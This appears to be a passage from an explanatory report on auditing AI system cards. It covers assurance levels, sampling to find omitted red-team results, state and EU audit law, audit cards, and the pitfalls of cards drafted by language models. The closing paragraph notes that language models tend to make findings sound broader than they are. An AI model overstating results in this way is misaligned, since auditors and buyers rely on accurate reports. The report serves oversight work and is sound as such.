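Auditors cannot find missing results by sampling the claims printed in a card. If Model M's developer had left out the red-team test of 24 August, in which 9 of 40 attempts succeeded, an auditor could check all 200 claims without learning of it. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the full list of test runs and look for each one in the card.

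The developer's list of test runs may be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with automatic records, such as server logs. Suppose the logs show 50 runs and the list has only 45 of them. If the auditor picks 20 runs at random from the logs, there is about a 93% chance that at least one will be missing from the list. This check works only if the logs cover every machine on which the developer ran tests.

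Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to detect withheld evidence, including comparing public and internal documents and offering whistleblowers protected channels and rewards. They also suggest compute accounting, which looks for undisclosed work by tracking how a company uses its computing power. It works better for large training runs than for safety tests, because 1,000 short answers use too little computing power to be noticed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

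### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors accepted without verification. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself |
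| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | That the sampled areas are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks |

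Checking a card against internal evidence requires at least AAL-2. At that level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, read samples of its test logs and interview staff from several departments. Brundage and colleagues expect these checks to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a long-running effort to hide something. An AAL-1 auditor can test the model for dangerous abilities but can't reliably tell whether the company's practice matches its documents.

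Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't consider the two higher levels feasible yet. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies followed the advice.

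The paper also explains why a correct audit of a card can mislead. A developer usually has many models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards and special versions for particular customers. An auditor could confirm every claim about the flagship product while a riskier system has no card at all. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. For a buyer of one product, an audit of that product's card may still be more useful than an audit of the company.

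### Who has to undergo an audit

Illinois requires independent audits, unlike New York and California, the other two US states with similar frontier AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later.

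The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that requires a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can publish its transparency report inside a system card, so the audit covers the parts of the card about catastrophic risk, but probably not the rest.

The auditor gets access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking, which would make it harder to recompute results. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted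 copy. Skipping the audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and doesn't tell them to rerun tests or check individual claims. But Brundage and colleagues write that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Unless such criteria emerge before 2028, one auditor might spend a week reading policies and another months on the records, and both could claim to have followed the act.

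Auditor independence is another weak point. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may worry about losing next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, where the auditors depended heavily on a few large clients, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In frontier AI, that dependence would be hard to avoid because there are so few large developers.

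One provision of the act could make the card itself easier to audit by requiring large developers to supply their summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which the act links to verifying claims about models. But nobody can usefully check these files unless they contain scores, versions and settings, and the act doesn't list those fields.

California has laws about auditors but doesn't make anyone hire one. The governor signed two on 9 September 2026:

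- SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to use one. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the agency's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.
- AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

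California's criteria could help an Illinois developer choose a competent auditor. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" but has no licensing system.

The EU relies on its regulator, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider under Article 91. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92, and can request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to compare a published card with the developer's internal records, but the Act doesn't require it to do so for every model.

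The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige any company to accept an audit.

### Documenting the audit

An audit report also needs scrutiny, because a favourable conclusion means little if the auditor had two days and no access to the records. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short document about the audit itself, which can also be a section of a model or system card. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

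Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports published between October 2023 and February 2025 to see how much of this information they contained. A report got 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. On that last topic, three reports gave a little information and the other 17 gave none.

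The scores are low partly because many of the reports were developers' accounts of their own tests, which had no outside auditor to describe. The scores also measure only what the reports disclosed, so a report that stated and justified the lack of any review could get full marks for review. Practice has improved somewhat since then. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and a new standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest.

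An audit card for Model M might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Topic | Audit of Model M's card (invented) |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Three people from an outside firm: two experienced model testers and a statistician |
| Subject | Card version 1.0, for model-m-001 under config-m-001 |
| Method | Checked all 20 main safety claims and a random 30 of the other 180; compared the run list with the server logs; reran one test |
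| Access and resources | Ten working days; evaluation records, individual answers and logs; no access to the weights |
| Selection and payment | The developer chose the firm and paid a fixed fee |
| Review | A second firm read the draft; the developer could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions |
| Assumption | The server logs include every test run |
| Limitations | English only; no search for other models |
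| Expiry | When the developer changes the snapshot or the configuration |

The expiry line matters because a system can change a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold. If the developer returned a signed configuration hash with each answer, a program could detect a recorded change and mark the audit as out of date.

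### Outside reviews so far

No published audit seems to have traced the claims in a full system card to the developer's internal records. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not exist at the end of 2025. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. As in an audit of a system card, an outside group assessed a company's written case, but the document was a risk report on one topic. Outside reviewers also examined OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model with public weights.

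Other outside work has tested systems instead of documents. Before release, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's models. Mythos Preview's review of part of the Opus 4.7 card came closer to a card audit, but Mythos Preview is Anthropic's own model.

### Whether generated cards help auditors

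A generated card can make sampling much more efficient. Suppose a script filled in 120 of the 200 claims in Model M's card from stored records. The auditor can have a program compare all 120 with the records and save the manual checks for the 80 claims in prose. If the ten errors are all in the prose, 30 random checks among those 80 have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, compared with 81% for 30 checks among all 200. This assumption is optimistic, because some errors may be in the stored records, but mistakes in wording are the ones a program is least likely to catch.

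Evidence links save time too, because they lead from a faulty test to every claim that depends on it.

The same links can create false confidence. If Model M's record contains a wrong rate and the generator repeats it in ten places, all ten passages will match the record, and a program that only follows the links will pass them. The auditor should therefore check every record behind a safety claim once against the raw data, and not count repetitions as further confirmation.

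A shared source can spread a mistake across companies. Reuel and colleagues explain that the Evaluation Cards system displays benchmark descriptions written by a language model without changing their content. The tool that writes the descriptions checks them for factual consistency, but any mistake it misses will appear wherever the description does. An auditor who compared pages about two different models would find the same description on both and might take this as independent support.

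Several teams often contribute to a handwritten card, and a contradiction between two sections can show an auditor where to look. A language model that drafts the whole card may smooth over such contradictions. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors need to know how a company produces its documents and what incentives the writers have. For a generated card, that means examining the template, the instructions to the language model, the files it received and the edits people made afterwards.

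The auditor can also test the generator. The auditor could change the number of harmful answers from 12 to 31 in a copy of Model M's records and generate the card again. If the table changes but the paragraph below it still describes harmful answers as rare, the prose doesn't depend on the evidence as closely as the links suggest. The auditor could then delete a failed red-team test from the copy to see whether the generator reports a gap or produces a card that looks complete.

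Auditors may soon depend on generated text too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material that is too sensitive for a company to share directly. The auditor would then check one machine-written summary against another, and language models tend to make findings sound broader than they are. A company could reduce that risk by letting the auditor choose the summarising model, write its instructions and read a random sample of the originals on the company's premises.
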